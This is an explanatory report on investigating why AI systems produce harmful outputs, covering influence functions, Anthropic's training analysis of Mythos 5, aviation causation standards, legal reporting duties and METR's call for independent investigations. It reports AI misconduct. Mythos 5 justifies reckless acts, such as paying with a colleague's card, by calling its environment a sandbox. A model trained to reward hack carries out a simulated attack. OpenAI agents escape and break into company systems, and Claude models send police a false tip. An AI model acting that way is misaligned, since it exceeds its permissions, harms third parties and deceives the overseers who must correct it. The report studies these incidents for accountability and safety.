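The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with eight billion weights, $H$ would have about 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible error, but developers normally stop earlier. Training the same model again with the data in a different random order also gives different weights, which can hide the tiny effect of one document.

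Researchers can check the estimates by removing random groups of training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual changes in output with the predicted ones. Bae and colleagues (2022) found that influence functions often poorly predicted the results of retraining neural networks. They better predicted the effect of a smaller change, in which further training nudges the finished model away from one example while keeping its other predictions much the same. Grosse and colleagues (2023) calculated influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, a size that makes checking them by repeated retraining impractical.

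In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote that existing methods for large models often produced estimates that correlated only weakly with the real results. Their own method, MAGIC, produced estimates that correlated almost perfectly in tests that included fine-tuning small language models. It follows the effect of each example through every step of the training run, so it needs a repeatable run and a lot of computation for each output. A provider might use it to find out which of the insurer's old letters taught a fine-tuned assistant the 30-day limit. Applying it to the original training of a large commercial model would be far harder.

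Even a perfect method might not find any single page responsible for an output. If thousands of web pages mention a 30-day limit, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, much as removing one of two incorrect documents from the context changes little while the other remains. The provider would learn more by removing all of the pages together.

### Anthropic's search for a cause in training

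After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic investigated at this larger scale why Mythos 5 was so prone to what it calls biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The company could not find a single root cause.

The most obvious possible cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If biased reasoning earned higher scores, it should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic searched the training records with AI classifiers and found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage and 2.0% near the end. For Claude Opus 5, the rate stayed at about 2.7%. The most common kind was an argument that the task's automatic tests wouldn't detect a broken rule.

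This is evidence against the simple explanation that training increasingly rewarded the habit. But the classifiers could find only written reasoning, so part of the fall might be because Mythos 5 had become less likely to write down its excuses.

Anthropic also found an excuse much closer to the one in the incident. In about 0.025% of its attempts, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from computer tasks in which faults made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was "a sandbox anyway". The model was in fact in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

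That is plausible, but the rates don't show whether it is true. Anthropic estimates that, in the tasks where the excuse was concentrated, it appeared in 0.65% of Mythos 5's attempts early in training and 0.14% late. Opus 5's late rate was slightly higher, at 0.21%, yet Opus 5 behaved much better in later tests.

The strongest evidence came from changing the training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more alignment exercises. Some of these were impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. An AI grader then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10 in simulated scenarios, with 1 as the best score:

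| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 6 | about 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment exercises | 2 | about 2.8 |
| Continued as the released Mythos 5 | 4 | about 4.1 |

The two continuations started from the same weights, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that the extra exercises reduced biased reasoning. But two training runs can differ by chance, and Anthropic would need to repeat both to measure how much the results vary.

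Anthropic trained two candidate versions of Mythos 5, one with early alignment exercises and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

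That conclusion is reasonable but less certain than the experimental result behind it. The later exercises were more extensive than the ones Anthropic had left out, and the released version also differed in that its training penalised unnecessary questions to the user. A model that has learned not to ask questions might be less likely to check whether it is allowed to attack something. An experiment that varied the exercises and the penalty separately could distinguish their effects.

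The missing exercises also can't explain where biased reasoning came from, though they might have corrected it. It was already common midway through training, and many of Anthropic's older models scored higher for it than Mythos 5.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, explains much of the difference between models in a related behaviour, breaking out of a restricted environment. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of its production models, including Mythos 5, never did. Training a model to reward hack can therefore make this sort of attack more likely. But because Mythos 5 never carried out the attack in the simulation, the result can't simply be applied to its own incident.

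## Reporting an output whose cause is not known

Anthropic published its investigation of Mythos 5 without finding a single root cause. Reports on AI incidents will often end this way, because the record is incomplete, the provider has retired the snapshot, or the tests were inconclusive. Investigators can still report a good deal, as long as they claim no more in each statement than the evidence for it supports.

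### Five kinds of finding

The table shows one way for the insurer to word its findings. The grades aren't an official standard, and the figures are invented.

| Finding | Evidence that suffices | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances established | Records from separate places agree, or an exact replay reproduces the scores | "The assistant replied '30 days' at 19:08 on 3 March. Its context included the old leaflet." |
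| Dependence tested | Many runs of the same snapshot with and without one change, plus a control edit | "The wrong deadline appeared in 184 of 200 runs with the old leaflet and 6 of 200 with the new one. The old leaflet very likely caused this reply." |
| Mechanism supported by internal evidence | A change to the model's internal numbers alters the output as predicted, and a matched control change doesn't | "When engineers replaced the features for the leaflet's 30-day limit with those for a 45-day limit, the assistant wrote '45' in 170 of 200 runs. This supports the view that it copied the figure." |
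| Origin in training supported | Repeated training runs that differ only in the data or method in question | "Three copies fine-tuned on old claims letters followed the leaflet in 81–88% of runs. Three copies fine-tuned without them did so in 35–44%." |
| Cause not determined | An account of what the investigators tested, ruled out and couldn't test | "Replacing the leaflet changed the error rate from 31% to 29% in 400 runs of each version, which is within the margin of error. The provider retired the snapshot before anyone could test the system prompt." |

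An investigator doesn't have to work through the table in order, since a finding of one kind can stand without the others.

"Cause not determined" needs an explanation, because it can describe very different situations. Perhaps nobody saved the context, so no test was possible. Perhaps the investigators ran good tests and found nothing. Or perhaps they know why "30" had a probability of 0.3, and a different random draw could have given a correct reply. In that last case, the report should give the probability and its causes, and state that random sampling then selected "30".

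Anthropic could have used wording like this in July. It could have said it had established that Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated, but had not determined whether this was why the model went ahead. It would then have had nothing to withdraw in September. OpenAI was more careful when it wrote that its changes "may have played a part" in GPT-4o's sycophancy, but "may" could mean a probability of 5% or 95%.

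### How accident investigators word a cause

Aviation has dealt with this problem for much longer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first standards for accident inquiries in 1951. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to the accident or incident". It defines contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.

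ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) explains how to word conclusions about causes. Investigators who are certain of a cause should state it as fact, and those who are reasonably sure should add "probable" or "likely". They must keep in the conclusion any qualifier they used in the analysis. If the evidence is insufficient, they should have "no hesitation" in stating that the causes remain undetermined. They may then give the most likely scenario, suitably qualified, but not a list of possible causes. They should also report important factors that they examined and eliminated, and ambiguities they couldn't resolve, such as which of two pilots was flying.

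The rule against listing possible causes makes sense for a conclusion, since readers tend to pick the one that suits them. But in an AI investigation, untested possibilities belong in the analysis, because another team may later get the access needed to test them.

US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates, but sets no percentage for "probable". The board can also leave a cause open, as it did after United Airlines Flight 585 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991. In its 1992 report, the board said it had found no conclusive evidence to explain the crash and named two likely events, a fault in the controls or an unusually severe atmospheric disturbance. It reopened the case after further incidents with the same type of aircraft, and in 2001 it attributed the crash to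 the rudder. AI investigators can reopen a case like this only if somebody has kept the snapshot as well as the logs.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) is more precise about proof. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. Investigators have to show that the factor existed and that it had an influence. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%, on a scale borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

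The ATSB has a separate category for an "other factor that increased risk". This includes factors that probably didn't contribute to an accident and factors for which the evidence was too weak to decide. Investigators can use it to report a danger without claiming that it caused the accident.

The ICAO and ATSB definitions can classify the same leaflet differently. In the earlier example, the error rate was 50% with the old leaflet and 40% with the new one. The old leaflet is a contributing factor under ICAO's definition, because removing it lowers the probability of the error. But as few as 20% of the errors might have depended on it, so the insurer couldn't show that this reply would probably have been right without it. Under the ATSB's definition, the leaflet would be an "other factor that increased risk". It would pass the 66% test on rates alone only if replacing it cut the error rate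 by at least about two thirds. A fall from 92% to 3% is well above that threshold.

As the ATSB points out, safety investigators can rarely calculate such probabilities and have to rely on judgement. They can't repeat an accident to see how often it happens, but an AI investigator with the right snapshot and context can run a model 200 times, and so has less excuse for leaving out the numbers.

The same percentage can also mean different things for causes further back. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) explains that the bureau judges each factor by its link to the next one in the chain, whereas investigations into responsibility usually judge it by its link to the accident itself. Suppose the insurer is 95% sure that the leaflet caused the reply, 70% sure that a failed update left the leaflet in the document store, and 70% sure that a staff cut caused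 the failed update. Every link passes the 66% test. If the links are independent and the staff cut could have mattered only through them, the probability that it contributed to the reply is

$$0.95 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.47.$$

An Australian civil court, which requires a probability above 50%, would reject that claim. The ATSB accepts weaker connections to the accident because it aims to find problems worth fixing, including remote ones. A report that uses this method should make clear that its findings about remote problems aren't judgments about who was responsible.

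Ezell and colleagues propose a similar chain for AI agents. It runs from system factors, such as training data and scaffolding, through contextual factors, such as the task and the available information, to errors in how the agent understands or carries out the task. In the insurer's case, software that fetches documents without checking their dates would be a system factor, and the old leaflet would be a contextual one. Separating the stages is useful because different people can fix the problems at each one.

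The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues in *Removal of causes in final reports* that calling a mistake a cause always implies blame, and asks investigators to write only of contributing factors. ICAO allows either term, but in its manual it suggests describing the event instead of the failing, so that "the flight crew's mismanagement of the aircraft's airspeed" becomes "the aircraft crossing the threshold 16 knots above" its reference speed. Describing the event also works well for AI models. "The agent described a malicious change as harmless" reports something in the transcript, whereas "the agent decided to deceive the reviewers" adds a claim about motive.

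### What the law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with explanation and causation. Both concern high-risk systems, for which the EU has postponed the main obligations. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as those used in recruitment. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision from the deployer.

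A decision is different from the output it relies on. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that the system scored her 41 out of 100 and that the employer interviewed only people who scored above 60. This describes the system's role but doesn't explain why she scored 41. The applicant could reply that when an employer simply follows the score, the main elements of the decision are whatever produced the score. That reading is reasonable, but the article's wording doesn't clearly require it.

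Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. They must report as soon as they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum time to report as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

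The causal link in Article 73 connects the system to the harm. If a system recommends ten times the right dose and the patient is injured, the provider can be sure of that link without knowing why the system recommended the dose. After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities.

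A low threshold suits such short deadlines. In a review of fatal air accidents from 1990 to 2016 cited by ICAO, only 25% of the final reports that countries made public appeared within a year of the accident, and 65% within two years. Under the European Commission's draft template for AI incidents, the initial report needs to give only the "likely cause", and the final report gives the definitive root causes, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

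In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice came closer to addressing why a system produced a particular result. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

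The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

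Telling a customer what would have changed her result is a causal explanation of one output. But the court offered this as a possible way to meet the duty, which covers only automated decisions about a person that use her data. Given the word "actually", a language model's own account of its reasons might not satisfy the court, because it may not describe what the system did.

The closest guidance for language models is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final version, published in July 2025, calls for companies that sign it to include a root cause analysis in their serious incident reports. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including inputs and failed safeguards. Companies must provide this only to the best of their knowledge, so "cause not determined" could be acceptable if they had seriously tried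 to find the cause.

None of these texts requires anyone to establish the cause of every harmful output. The insurer's customer would probably have no claim under any of them, because the assistant answered a question and made no decision about her, and because a missed deadline is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

American reporting rules also deal mainly with events. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But one category covers models that use "deceptive techniques" against their developer to subvert its controls in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether a company has to report may therefore depend on how it interprets the model's behaviour, and Anthropic found Mythos 5's behaviour difficult to interpret.

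In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had sent police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the US administration then told AI companies to notify those affected and deal with such incidents. A company can notify police that a tip was false before it knows why the model sent it.

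### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR wants AI companies to systematically log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 such incidents at the major developers. METR thinks independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

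An investigation would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR asks for access of several kinds, which would support different findings:

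- **Complete transcripts or environments** would help investigators to establish the circumstances.
- **Staff interviews** could fill gaps in the logs, for instance about who saw a warning and what they did next.
- **Running the models** would let investigators reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and test what it depends on.
- **Searches of training data** with AI classifiers would show how often similar incidents occurred in training. This would suggest an origin, but a behaviour can be common in training without training having caused it.
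- **Ablation tests**, in which developers remove part of the training data and train again, would provide much better evidence of an origin.

One gap in the proposal is that investigators who can run a model but can't read or change its activations could test what an output depends on, but not how the model produced it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner.

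### Who sets the terms

METR's Hugging Face investigation with Redwood Research had far less access. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objects that the company chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The Indian Express reports that the investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices and were at first invited for two days. Ajeya Cotra said they learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on their last day there.

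Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. METR said in a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026) that OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope.

ICAO requires each country to have an investigation authority independent of any body that could interfere with its work. The rules, as quoted in *Introduction to Accident Investigation*, give it "unrestricted authority" over how it investigates. The country where an accident occurs must protect the evidence and keep it in safe custody. OpenAI may have preserved its encrypted research model, but the investigators couldn't run it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that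 if outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems without destroying their makers' intellectual property, they can inspect AI systems too.

Independence matters even if everyone at the company is honest. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* points out that the developer has the quickest access to the evidence and also the strongest commercial reasons to settle on a coherent story. That pressure makes it hard to conclude that the cause has not been determined.

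More time doesn't necessarily lead to more disclosure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later spent 11 weeks studying how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could at least disclose this and describe the important redactions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing. If a company removes the evidence for a causal finding, readers can't check the finding's grade, so the report should name the kind of evidence that is missing.

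Sidhu and colleagues raise basic questions that even independent investigators would have to settle: what incident reports are for, how much causal information an early report should contain, and how to balance fixed categories with free text. They propose that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. These labels work well for dates but are too coarse for causes, because "estimated" could describe either a guess or a conclusion drawn from an experiment with 400 runs.

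They also ask whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many, which affects what investigators can claim. Suppose the assistant gave the wrong deadline to 400 customers while the old leaflet was in use, and the insurer's test rates apply to all of them. At least 97% of the errors, or about 387, depended on the leaflet. If the rates were instead 50% and 40%, the insurer could attribute at least 80 of the 400 errors to the leaflet, but it would have to write "not determined" for each customer because it couldn't tell which errors those were.

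### Whether "not determined" excuses the developer

A company that has harmed somebody may welcome a finding of "cause not determined", and may even have contributed to it by deleting its logs early or retiring the model snapshot. If people must prove why a model went wrong before they can hold its company responsible, the companies with the least understood models and the poorest records will be the safest from blame.

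A company can still be responsible for an output whose cause is unknown if it failed to keep records it should have kept, ignored a known risk, or left out an obvious safeguard. Jackson and Ford list three warnings OpenAI had before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, another team found related activity after an automated security alert. On 5 July, an outage on the message board set off a security incident. The attack came six days later. Even without knowing what in training made the agents behave that way, critics can ask why OpenAI didn't stop them after any of these warnings.

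Safeguards can be easier to test than causes. Suppose the insurer could have used a simple program to check every deadline against the customer's policy. The insurer can run that program on the recorded reply to see whether it would have blocked "30 days". The result is the same whether the figure came from the leaflet, the model's weights or random sampling.

This works only for safeguards that act on the output. If the missing safeguard was a monthly check for outdated documents, it would have helped only if the outdated leaflet caused the error. The insurer may have been careless to skip the check, but it can't be blamed for this customer's loss on that basis unless the leaflet is shown to have caused the error. For the same reason, a company may have shown poor judgement by ignoring a warning, but that doesn't show that acting on it would have prevented the harm.

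"Known risk" can also be applied too broadly. If it were enough to know that language models sometimes make mistakes, a company would be responsible for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI's warnings carry more weight because they concerned the same message board in the weeks before the attack. If a model does something harmful that nobody had seen before, the company might have had good records, reasonable safeguards and no warning. Holding it responsible would then require a different principle, such as strict liability, under which whoever profits from a risky product pays for the harm it causes, even without being at fault.

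Missing records create a further difficulty. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence. A court can also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. These rules help people who can't inspect a model. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so it may be little help if the company never kept a log. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the money someone loses when an insurer rejects a claim for arriving late.

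Treating missing logs more harshly would give companies a reason to keep logs, as long as it didn't punish them for admitting that a cause is unknown. If "not determined" always counted against a company, it would have a reason to offer a confident explanation that outsiders couldn't check.
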